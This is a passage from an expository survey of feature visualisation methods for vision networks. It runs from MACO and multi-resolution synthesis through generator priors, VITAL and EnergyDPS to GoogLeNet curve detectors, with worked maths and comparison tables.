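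*Feature Visualization* cites evidence for both of these effects but leaves open which matters in practice. An ordinary search keeps improving its image for a very long time, so preconditioning may only speed it up. But when Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert switched off every other regulariser, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. Baust and colleagues count such methods as implicit regularisation, which changes how the search measures distance between images without changing the objective.

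The scaling in the Fourier parameterisation seems to delay high frequencies without preventing them. Because they move slowly, they build up less in a search that stops after 2,560 steps, so the published image contains fewer of them whether or not they would eventually have appeared. They did appear in a network with stronger high-frequency gradients. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier parameterisation to make ten images for each of the 1,000 logits of a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

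### Fixing the magnitudes

Fel and colleagues replaced the scaling with a strict limit. They write each Fourier coefficient as $r e^{i\varphi}$, where $r$ is the magnitude of the wave and $\varphi$ its phase. Their method, magnitude-constrained optimisation or MACO, sets every $r$ to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau \Big[ a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big].$$

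The image can't accumulate high-frequency energy, however long the search runs, and there is no $\lambda$ to choose. The restriction is less severe than it sounds, because people recognise objects mainly from phase, which determines where the waves line up to form edges and shapes. The search takes 256 steps and transforms the image by adding random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and cropping to a random part, on average a quarter of the image.

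Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier parameterisation and with a search on pixels. For the Fourier and pixel methods, they used ten transformations from the software that accompanies *Feature Visualization*. They made 500 class images per method for each of three networks, the vision transformers ViT and FlexiViT and the deep convolutional network ResNetV2. They computed the Fréchet Inception Distance and a plausibility score, which measures how far an image lies from real photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. Lower values are better for both measures.

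| Measure and method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| Plausibility, Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| Plausibility, pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| Fréchet distance, MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| Fréchet distance, Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| Fréchet distance, pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |

MACO was best throughout, although its lead on the Fréchet distance for ResNetV2 was less than 2%. The difference was clearest when six other classifiers labelled the images. For images made on ResNetV2, they gave the intended label to 82% to 97% of the MACO images and 20% to 64% of the Fourier ones. MACO images also helped people predict the networks' responses better than Fourier images did.

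It is less clear how much of this is due to the fixed magnitudes. In a separate test on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed the components of MACO one after another. Without the crops and noise, its Fréchet distance rose from about 208 to 324.5, which is worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier method without transformations. Its plausibility score remained slightly better, at 707 against 736. Most of the improvement on this network therefore depended on the transformations, which had differed between the two methods. The crops and noise made the images more realistic but lowered the average logit from 11.7 to about 5.

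Fixed magnitudes also exclude legitimate images. A clear sky has much less fine detail than the average photograph, and a close-up of gravel has more, but all MACO images have the same magnitude at any given frequency. Because the total energy is fixed, the search can't leave every unneeded region blank. Visualisations often contain repeated or irrelevant elements, and Fel and colleagues deal with them by averaging the pixel gradients over the search and making regions with small gradients transparent. They acknowledge that an image may need an unnatural spectrum to show a misleading feature the network has learned, and their measures would give such an image a poor score.

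### Optimising several resolutions together

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, kept every image available and changed the variables again. They build a picture from components $P_r$ of increasing resolution, from a single pixel to the full 224 by 224:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big( \sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r) \Big).$$

The software enlarges every component to full size and adds them up. The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. All the components change at each step.

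They applied the method to CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of 512 numbers and gives similar lists to an image and a caption that belong together. The search adjusts an image to make its list as similar as possible to that of a chosen caption. It takes 100 steps of plain gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.2. Each step averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise. Three versions of CLIP supply the gradient, although one is enough.

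A search on pixels alone produced typical adversarial patterns. Adding shifts and noise and using three models produced some structure, but the picture was still incoherent. Adding the resolution components made it recognisable, and its energy fell with frequency as $1/f^2$, as in photographs. Fort and Whitaker judged the pictures by eye, so there is no measurement to compare with those for MACO.

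They say they have no complete theory of why this works, but the change of variables explains part of it. Take two pixels, ignore the tanh, and write $x_1 = p + q_1$ and $x_2 = p + q_2$, where both pixels share $p$. If the gradient with respect to the pixels is $(1, 1)$, a step of size $\epsilon$ moves $p$ by $2\epsilon$ and each $q$ by $\epsilon$, so both pixels rise by $3\epsilon$. If the gradient is $(1, -1)$, $p$ doesn't move, and each pixel changes by only $\epsilon$. Patterns that many pixels share therefore grow faster, much as they do under $1/f$ scaling. In a full image, the gradient of the coarsest component is the sum of the gradients of all 50,176 pixels.

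The speed advantage can't be the whole explanation, because the finest component alone can represent any image, including noise. Fort and Whitaker found that the method needed the shifts and noise as well as the multiple resolutions. Some versions of CLIP also gave particularly bad pictures for no obvious reason. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) has since applied the method, starting from a uniform grey picture, to vision-language models, which take images and text as input.

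### Choosing regularisers by eye

Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of their four regularisers and, by looking at the results, selected four combinations that complemented each other. For the "gorilla" output, one combination brought out fine detail, another brought out coarse shapes, and some left only sparse outlines of the important regions. These differences came from the regularisers, since the unit was the same each time.

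An essay published by Explainable Intelligent Systems objects that such a procedure optimises twice, since the software adjusts pixels to raise an activation and researchers adjust the software until the images look intelligible. The essay compares these researchers to a psychologist who tries one statistical analysis after another until a result is significant. If people keep only the methods that produce readable images, readable images are poor evidence that networks learn features people can understand. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, makes a related point when he calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation". The regulariser expresses the network's state in terms of natural images before a viewer interprets the result.

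The essay treats feature visualisation as exploratory research, a necessary first step before anyone can state a clear hypothesis. It suggests that the images show the most intelligible part of what a unit does.

Hand-designed regularisers also allow a stronger argument that the structure in an image comes from the network. A blur contains no information about gorillas or beetles, yet optimising with the same blur produces a gorilla for one output and a beetle for another. Yosinski and colleagues point to beetles whose structure extends over more than 100 pixels, much further than any of their regularisers reach, so that structure must have come from the network. The argument is most convincing when the settings stay fixed for all units, because a researcher who tunes them for each image could steer it towards an expected shape. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published images for every channel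 of GoogLeNet, which lets readers see the failures as well as the successes.

This answers the concern that regularisers invent what appears in an image, but they can also hide what a network has learned. When Baust and colleagues smoothed only the gradient, their images of the king crab class contained only fine details. When they smoothed the image itself, coarse shapes appeared too, including people in the background holding the crab, as in some of the training photographs. A researcher who had tried only the first method could have missed that the network associates king crabs with people. CLIP responds to written words, so an image optimised to match a caption tends to spell out the caption's content. Fort and Whitaker deliberately suppressed this by giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight in the objective, which makes better pictures but hides the fact that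 writing raises the score.

Images that lack overall structure are just as hard to interpret. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues notes that hand-designed regularisers mostly enforce the local statistics of photographs, and that images for "bell pepper" often contain several pieces of pepper scattered about. Like the repeated motifs in fooling images, these scattered pieces could mean that the network has learned parts rather than whole objects. But they could also come from the search, since changing pixels separately can raise the activation more easily by adding another patch of green skin than by arranging the patches into one pepper. Researchers have tried concentrating the changes near the centre of the image, starting the search from an average of photographs, and enlarging the picture in stages. These methods made the images somewhat more coherent, but each added settings that someone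 had to choose.

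## Priors learned from real images

Hand-designed regularisers contain no information about what a whole bell pepper looks like, which is one reason images made with them often show scattered pieces of one. A second network trained on photographs can supply the missing structure. The images become far more realistic, but part of what they show may come from the second network rather than the unit under study.

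### Searching a generator's codes

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, stopped optimising pixels and used a generator, a network $G$ that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The search changes only the code $y$:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \big[\, a(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\| \,\big].$$

At each step, the software generates the image $G(y)$, runs it through the network under study and measures the unit's activation. The backward pass then goes through both networks, from the unit to the image and then to the code $y$. The code has 4,096 entries, while the image has more than 150,000 pixel values, so the search can reach only a small part of the space of images.

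The generator's training determines which part. For each training photograph, the software recorded the activations in the first of the three later layers of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The generator learned to rebuild the photograph from these activations. Its output had to be close to the photograph pixel by pixel, produce activations in CaffeNet similar to the photograph's, and be classified as real by another network trained to tell generated images from real ones. The last requirement discourages the blur that Dosovitskiy and Brox got from inverters trained on pixel error alone.

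A code chosen without limits can be unlike any that a photograph would produce. Nguyen and colleagues therefore set $\lambda = 0.005$ and clipped each entry to between zero and three standard deviations, computed from the codes of real photographs. The clipping substantially improved the images. They chose the remaining settings by a random search for the best-looking results. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

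Which layer the code comes from also matters. Generators that started from a convolutional layer produced the same fragments over and over, although such layers contain more detail about a photograph. Each entry of a convolutional code affects only a small region, so the search has to adjust the regions separately, and nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. In the later layers, every entry depends on the whole image, and changing one can alter an object's size, position or number. Codes from the first of these later layers gave the most coherent pictures.

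The generator worked for some networks it had not been trained with. An AlexNet that classifies scenes gave realistic pictures of places, although the generator had learned only from ImageNet. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50. Both networks are more accurate than CaffeNet, so a poor picture doesn't mean that the network has learned poor features. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator suits networks that resemble CaffeNet, or that gradients degrade as they pass through deeper networks. Under either explanation, the pictures aren't a fair comparison of what different architectures have learned.

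### Sampling instead of climbing

The realistic pictures had little variety. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the search kept returning a close-up of one plant on a green background. The photographs that activated the unit most looked much the same, while a random selection of cardoon photographs was far more varied. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, set out to draw samples from a distribution of images instead of climbing to one peak. The distribution combines a prior $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself, with the classifier's probability for the class $c$:

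$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x).$$

At each step the sampler changes the image by

$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1\, g_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon_2\, g_{\text{class}} + \epsilon_3\, z,$$

where $g_{\text{prior}}$ is the gradient of $\log p(x)$ with respect to the image, $g_{\text{class}}$ is the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x)$, and $z$ is random noise. The first term makes the image more like a photograph of anything, the second makes it more like the class, and the third keeps the sampler moving. Setting the three constants to $(0, 1, 0)$ gives the unconstrained search that produces fooling images. The squared-norm penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used corresponds to $(\lambda, 1, 0)$ with a Gaussian prior, under which a blank image is the most probable of all. Seen this way, a hand-designed regulariser is also a prior, just a crude one.

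Nobody has a formula for the probability of a photograph, but the sampler needs only the gradient of its logarithm, which a denoising autoencoder can estimate. If $R(x)$ is the output of a network trained to remove Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then for small $\sigma$

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The denoiser moves an input towards more probable values, and dividing the change by $\sigma^2$ approximates the gradient of the log density. For example, suppose that $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the true gradient is $-x$. The best denoiser returns $x/(1+\sigma^2)$. For $x = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, it returns about 1.980, and dividing the change of −0.0198 by $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ gives −1.98, close to the true value of −2.

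A denoiser that worked directly on pixels modelled photographs badly, and the sampler moved slowly. The best version changes the generator's input code instead of the pixels, and its denoiser converts the code into an image and back into a code. The constants are $10^{-5}$ for the prior, 1 for the class and $10^{-17}$ for the noise. With noise this faint, the procedure is hardly a sampler in the strict sense, so the proportions of its images don't reliably estimate probabilities, but the images are much more varied.

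The same method can maximise the activation of a hidden unit. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to an AlexNet neuron known as a face detector, and the resulting images included several types of human and dog faces, the windows of a house, and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. A single image of a face would not have shown that the neuron also responds to things that barely resemble one.

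When a captioning network replaced the classifier, the method failed to produce good images of people or giraffes, which are not categories in the generator's training set. Some of the results were fooling images, which scored well for a caption but which people could not recognise. A learned prior makes such images less common but does not rule them out.

### Matching the statistics of photographs

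The prior can also come from the studied network's own activations on real images, without a generator. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in each channel have a similar distribution to those produced by a set of reference images. The references are random photographs of the class being visualised or, for a unit inside the network, the image patches that activate it most.

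VITAL compares activations without regard to their position. Suppose a channel detects eyes and has four positions. The current image gives activations of 9, 1, 8 and 7, because the search has produced three eyes, while a reference photograph gives 0, 6, 0 and 1. VITAL sorts both lists and pairs the values by rank, so the 9 gets a target of 6, the 8 a target of 1, and the 7 and the 1 both get a target of 0. The average squared difference is $(9 + 49 + 49 + 1)/4 = 27$. The search reduces it by keeping one eye and removing the other two, whereas activation maximisation would reward all three.

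Matching channels can also copy features that don't affect the unit. Photographs of birds contain grass, so channels that detect grass are active in the references for a beak detector. A second version of VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target unit. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces the unit's activation back through the network. If the attribution is right, a grass channel that contributes nothing to the beak detector drops out of the comparison.

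Görgün and colleagues generated images for ImageNet classes and recorded how often two classifiers assigned the intended class. The classifiers were the network used to generate the images and CLIP, which was not used to generate them. The comparison includes the Fourier parameterisation, MACO with its fixed magnitudes, and DeepInversion, an earlier method that combines the class logit with feature statistics and does not run on vision transformers.

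| Images | ResNet-50: own label | ResNet-50: CLIP's label | ViT-L-32: own label | ViT-L-32: CLIP's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | not given | 69.1% | not given | 65.8% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | not applicable | not applicable |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |

Measured with CLIP, VITAL's images come close to real photographs. The low figures for MACO are hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues, who found that outside classifiers recognised most of the MACO images made on ResNetV2. The two comparisons used different networks, settings and evaluation models, and each was run by the team that developed the winning method.

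Görgün and colleagues also tested 58 people. In the most demanding task, participants described a class image in their own words, and software measured how close each description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than any other method's. In another task, participants rated how well an image for an inner unit matched the patches that activate it most. VITAL also scored highest here, but its images are optimised to resemble those patches, so the free descriptions are better evidence. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image and two to three minutes for an inner unit, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

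These tests show that people can interpret the images, but they don't show that the images describe the unit. VITAL's basic objective for visualising classes uses only the activations of earlier layers and omits the class logit. If someone altered the last layer so that the network labelled peppers as cucumbers, this version would still produce the same pepper from the same reference photographs. Relevance weighting makes the objective depend on the unit again. Even then, a pattern that strongly activates the unit is unlikely to appear if it occurs in none of the reference photographs.

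### Optimising a prompt

Diffusion models are now the usual source of realistic images, and the simplest way to steer one is through its text prompt. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers $c$, and the search adjusts $c$ to raise the average activation of the images it produces:

$$c^* = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid c)} \big[ s(x) \big],$$

where $s(x)$ is the activation of the unit for image $x$.

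*DiG-IN* (2023) describes a search that starts from a text prompt. The software generates eight pictures of each of many objects, using the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the object's name, and begins the optimisation from the prompt whose pictures activate the neuron most on average. For highly specialised neurons, the optimised images were much more accurate than those generated from text alone. The method shows one concept per neuron and is not designed to list every concept a neuron detects.

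The method in *Diffexplainer* (2024) optimises a soft prompt, in which some of the words are free lists of numbers that need not correspond to any real word. *DEXTER* (2025) searches only actual words, so a person can read the prompt as well as look at the image, but this restriction seems to make some features harder to activate. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues ran DEXTER on a feature that visually suggests wings, and its best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This result covers only one feature and comes from researchers proposing a competing method. It fits the plausible explanation that prompts can easily specify "bell pepper" but have no words for a particular curve or mesh that a unit inside the network detects.

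### The closest distribution to photographs

Zhou and colleagues put these methods into one mathematical framework. Their answer to the question of what a unit detects is a whole distribution of images $q$. It should activate the unit to a chosen average level $m$ and otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution $p$ of natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal:

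$$\min_q \; \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_x q(x)\, s(x) \ge m.$$

To solve it, give the condition on the activation a multiplier $\beta$ and set the derivative with respect to each $q(x)$ to zero. This yields $\log\big(q(x)/p(x)\big) = \beta s(x) + \text{constant}$, and therefore

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The natural distribution is tilted towards images that activate the unit, and a higher target $m$ requires a larger $\beta$. If $s$ is the logarithm of a class probability and $\beta = 1$, this is the distribution that the Plug & Play sampler aims at.

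Suppose a unit responds to tennis balls and there are only four types of image. Landscapes make up 0.9 of all images and give an activation of 0. Tennis courts make up 0.09 and give 1, and tennis balls make up 0.01 and give 5. A particular kind of noise has a probability of $10^{-9}$ but gives 12. At $\beta = 1$, the weights $p e^{\beta s}$ are 0.9, 0.245, 1.484 and 0.00016. Dividing each by their sum, 2.629, gives the first column of results below.

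| Image type | $p$ | $s$ | $q$ at $\beta = 1$ | $q$ at $\beta = 2$ | $q$ at $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 0.9 | 0 | 34% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
| Tennis court | 0.09 | 1 | 9% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| Tennis ball | 0.01 | 5 | 56% | 89% | 0.8% |
| Noise | $10^{-9}$ | 12 | 0.006% | 11% | 99.2% |
| Mean activation | | | 2.9 | 5.7 | 11.9 |

At $\beta = 1$, tennis balls make up 56% of images, up from 1%, and courts still appear as a weaker association. At $\beta = 3$, nearly everything is noise. The change is abrupt, and noise overtakes tennis balls at $\beta = \ln 10$, or about 2.3. However accurate a prior is, it only makes noise less likely, and a large enough weight on activation will still produce it.

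Regularised optimisation, by contrast, looks for the single image with the highest $\beta s(x) + \log p(x)$. At $\beta = 1$ the four types score −0.1, −1.4, 0.4 and −8.7, so the search returns only a tennis ball. At $\beta = 3$ it returns noise. Someone who sees only the ball can't tell that courts also activate the unit a little.

A single peak can mislead in another way when there are many pixels. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions. Its most probable point is zero, a blank image, but samples lie about $\sqrt{d}$ away. The chance that a sample falls within half that distance of zero is at most $e^{-9d/64}$, which is $e^{-21168}$ for an image of GoogLeNet's input size. Optimisation therefore moves towards an image that is very unlike a typical one, because it moves towards the most probable image.

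Dataset examples correspond to a hard cut-off, which keeps only the images above some activation. In the tennis example, a threshold of 0.9 leaves 90% courts, most of them barely above it, while a threshold of 1.1 leaves almost only balls. Zhou and colleagues prove that, at the same average activation, the tilted distribution is never further from $p$ than the truncated one. They are right that the cut-off is arbitrary, but a finite dataset has an advantage over the formula, because noise with a probability of $10^{-9}$ will almost certainly not appear in a collection of a million photographs.

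The framework also describes the limits of prompts. A text-to-image model can reach only the distributions that some prompt produces. The best of these has a distance from $p$ of at least the tilted distribution's distance from $p$ plus its own distance from the tilted distribution. This bound holds for any restricted family and doesn't show that the second distance is large. The size of that distance depends on the unit and has to be measured experimentally.

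### Guiding a diffusion model by a unit's activation

The tilted distribution can't be sampled directly, because nobody can list all images with their probabilities. EnergyDPS, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as the prior and pushes it towards the unit during denoising. No text is involved. Let $x_i$ be the image at noise level $i$, starting from pure noise at the highest level. Each step then works as follows:

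1. The diffusion model estimates the clean image $\hat x_0$ hidden in $x_i$.
2. The software takes an ordinary denoising step, which combines $x_i$ with $\hat x_0$ and adds a little fresh noise.
3. It runs $\hat x_0$ through the network under study, computes the unit's activation $s(\hat x_0)$, and adds $\zeta_i \beta\, \partial s(\hat x_0)/\partial x_i$ to the result, where $\zeta_i$ is a step size.

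The unit is measured on the clean estimate because the network was trained on photographs and its response to a very noisy image would mean little. This is also where the method stops being exact. A noisy image is compatible with many clean ones, and exact guidance would follow the gradient of

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[\, e^{\beta s(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_i \,\big],$$

an average over all of them. EnergyDPS replaces this with the activation for one clean estimate, which is roughly a blend of the possibilities. Suppose that $x_i$ could equally well turn out to be a tennis ball, with an activation of 5, or a landscape, with 0. At $\beta = 1$ the exact quantity is $\ln\big((e^5 + 1)/2\big)$, or about 4.3, but a faint blend of ball and landscape might hardly activate the unit at all.

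Zhou and colleagues prove that exact guidance would sample from the tilted distribution $q$. They acknowledge that EnergyDPS uses approximate guidance instead, so that one diffusion model can be used for thousands of units without further training. In their experiments, they also switched the guidance off whenever the activation passed a preset cap. The images therefore come from something like $q$, and the proof doesn't apply to them.

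They tested the method on DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels. The units were features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, which separates a layer's activations into a large dictionary of directions. To score a feature, they added 0.3 times its highest activation in the image to 0.7 times its average positive activation. They chose 100 features at random from those with high activations and tuned each method to reach about the level of the top four ImageNet photographs. Four people then looked at four images per feature, without knowing the method, and described what the images had in common. They rated how clear this shared concept was as 1 (not visible), 2 (a vague hint), 3 (reasonably visible) or 4 (very clear).

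| Method | Mean activation | Reported human score | Mean of all four raters | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 1.92 | 2.02 | 48 |
| Diffexplainer | 15.34 | 1.95 | 1.79 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 2.92 | 2.88 | 96 |

The reported scores match the average of the first three raters only. Including the fourth changes the scores slightly and puts MACO ahead of Diffexplainer. All four raters scored EnergyDPS highest, but by very different margins. One gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02. Two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, also preferred EnergyDPS. Because the four raters disagree this much, EnergyDPS's first place is more certain than the size of its lead. Zhou and colleagues also describe their MACO baseline as optimising pixels, whereas the published method changes only the phases of an image's frequencies, so the baseline's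 scores may understate how well MACO performs.

EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for Diffexplainer. Its advantage over MACO was larger in an earlier layer (0.72 against 0.44), but in a later layer both scored 0.43.

One feature's apparent meaning changed with the strength of the guidance. At low activations, the images contained green surfaces and line markings, often with no ball. At high activations, they always contained a prominent tennis ball but the surroundings varied, so a method that shows only the strongest activations would have missed the feature's response to tennis courts.

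EnergyDPS takes twice as long per image as MACO and uses about twice the memory, because it runs many denoising steps. Zhou and colleagues also note a more basic limitation, which is that a prior of natural images favours natural-looking explanations and may miss evidence the model uses but people find unnatural.

### The prior's content or the unit's

Görgün and colleagues object to generators and similar priors on the ground that nobody can tell which parts of the image come from the network under study. The formula for $q$ makes the objection precise. Divide the content of an image into $u$, which the unit responds to, and $v$, which it ignores. Then

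$$q(u, v) \propto p(u)\, e^{\beta s(u)} \; p(v \mid u), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q(v \mid u) = p(v \mid u).$$

With a perfect prior, everything the unit ignores appears exactly as often as it does in natural images with the same $u$. If 80% of photographed birds sit on branches, 80% of the images generated for a pure bird detector will include a branch. A perfect prior therefore restores the correlation between bird and branch that researchers began generating inputs to remove.

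Nguyen and colleagues argued in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs* that if the image synthesized for a "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. This inference is reasonable for a search without a learned prior, but a generator trained on photographs may add grass even if the neuron doesn't respond to it.

The frequency of branches in generated images can still reveal whether the bird unit responds to them. Suppose a branch adds 1 to the unit's activation. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of a branch rise from 4 to $4e$, or about 10.9, and its share of images rises from 80% to 92%. To detect this increase, a researcher would have to generate many images and compare them with ordinary pictures of birds from the same prior. A more direct check is to paint out the branch in a generated image and see whether the activation falls, though a careless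 edit can itself change the activation.

Another approach is to keep the prior fixed and change what the network has learned. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 of altered copies. The copies were cut into quarters and randomly reassembled for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The same generator, which had never been trained on such pictures, was used with all three networks. It produced coherent objects with natural colours and sharp detail for the ordinary classes, and cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail for the altered ones.

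This is the best evidence that images made with a learned prior still reflect what the unit detects, because the generator alone would have favoured the normal version every time. In a related experiment, the researchers took five classes whose images rarely showed the whole object in a standard pose, such as "school bus", and moved the few standard photographs of each into a new class. Visualisations of a retrained network then showed whole buses for the new class and partial views for the old one. Both experiments concern large, visible properties of images for class outputs, which the researchers judged by eye. They don't establish whether the unit or the generator is the source of a finer detail, such as the branch a bird sits on, or of anything in an image for a hidden unit.

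The reverse comparison keeps the unit fixed and changes the prior, because content found under very different priors probably comes from the unit. Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. The automatic quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and they concluded that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. But the score measures how good a picture looks. To find out what the unit contributes, researchers would have to ask people to describe the images from each prior and see where the descriptions agree.

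They also compared guided images with unguided ones, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. For one feature, the distance between two unguided sets was 0.32. The distance between guided and unguided sets was 29.7 at a mean activation of about 6 and 64.7 at about 16. The guidance clearly changes what the diffusion model produces, but noise or an irrelevant object would also increase the distance.

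Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that very different images can produce similarly high activation. They added a second objective to the guidance, which rewarded images that CLIP matched to a description of a great white shark. As they increased its influence, the content of the images changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They use this result to argue against adding other objectives to the search. The argument applies equally to priors, which also enter the formula as a factor that multiplies $e^{\beta s(x)}$. If very different images activate the unit about equally, the prior determines which of them a viewer sees.

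These comparisons can't recover anything the prior excludes altogether. Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers use faint patterns that people don't notice, and training a generator to produce convincing photographs does little to make it reproduce them. Every image it makes for a unit could therefore pass the tests above, with each visible detail correctly traced to the unit, and still omit part of what the unit detects. To look for that part, researchers need to search without the learned prior, which will produce images that are hard to interpret.

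## What the images have shown about layers, units and directions

The best-known findings about units come from images made with hand-designed regularisers, such as the GoogLeNet images that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published. Other researchers have since tested some of GoogLeNet's units by other means, which matters because a generated image alone only suggests what a unit detects.

### From edges to objects

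The images in *Feature Visualization* show a progression through GoogLeNet, from edges in the first layer to textures, more complicated patterns, parts of objects and finally whole objects. The stages overlap a good deal. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, which summarised a survey of the first five layers, those layers already contain detectors for curves, circles, spirals and triangles, and even for eyes and very small heads.

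Part of the progression follows from the network's design. A neuron in GoogLeNet's first layer receives input from a patch only 7 pixels square, so it couldn't detect a dog whatever the training data. But the design doesn't determine how later units use earlier ones, which researchers can check by examining the weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector that combines detectors for wheels and windows, and a dog-head detector that combines detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The paper calls such a group of connected features a circuit.

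*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes early units that respond when one side of their patch contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. *Zoom In* suggests that the network uses them to find the boundaries of objects, since the background of a photograph is often out of focus. The researchers found these units confusing at first, so they are unlikely to have simply seen what they expected.

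Vision transformers show a similar progression, although their design lets even early layers combine information from distant parts of the image. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi and colleagues (2022) had to search for units that gave readable images, and settled on neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which process each image patch separately. The images for early layers showed abstract patterns, and those for late layers showed objects. The activations also preserved information about where things were in the image until the last layer, which seemed to pool information from the whole picture.

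Ghiasi and colleagues found that the transformers' predictions depended much less on high-frequency content than those of convolutional networks. The work that introduced MACO found that class images for a vision transformer contained far too much high-frequency energy. Both findings can be true despite the apparent conflict, because a network may rely little on fine detail in photographs and still respond strongly when a search adds fine patterns that no photograph contains.

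### Ten curve detectors

Few researchers doubt that networks contain edge detectors. Detectors for ears, wheels or faces are more controversial, because some researchers think networks rely mostly on texture or imperceptible patterns, and that people have misread the units that look meaningful. Curve detectors are a useful test case because they are only slightly more complex than edge detectors, and curves are easy to draw.

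In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in 3b, an early layer of GoogLeNet. Each unit responds most strongly to curves of a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. They wanted to show that curves cause the response rather than merely correlate with it, that the units respond to many kinds of curve and have no unrelated second function, and that together they cover all orientations.

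Activation maximisation produced a curve every time, even when the search also rewarded images for differing from one another. The curves had contrasting colours on either side and short lines perpendicular to them. These lines also appear in images from other networks, and nobody has a settled explanation for them. The result is good evidence that curves cause the strongest responses, but a unit could still respond to something else at moderate activations.

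Cammarata and colleagues collected photographs across the full range of activations for unit 379. It was active in only 11% of cases. The photographs that activated it most contained curves like the one in the generated image. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned. The most negative values before the ReLU came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

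Many of the top photographs showed clocks, which raises the bird-and-branch problem again. Attribution could settle it here because, before the ReLU, the unit's activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so multiplying each of these by its weight gives its exact contribution. The researchers then generated an image for the combination of neurons that had contributed. It showed the curve in the photograph, so the unit was responding to the rims of the clocks.

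Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number from each range of activation, and he sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and images with no curve. His labels matched the activations well. Some images in which he had seen no curve still activated the unit, and attribution revealed faint curves in many of them. He had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and could no longer judge the subtle cases. Relabelling these images as curves is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the original labels because the images were selected for rechecking based on their activations.

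Sampling every range equally hides how rare strong activations are. The researchers therefore also measured how much each level of activation adds to the unit's average output,

$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \sum_a a \, p(a),$$

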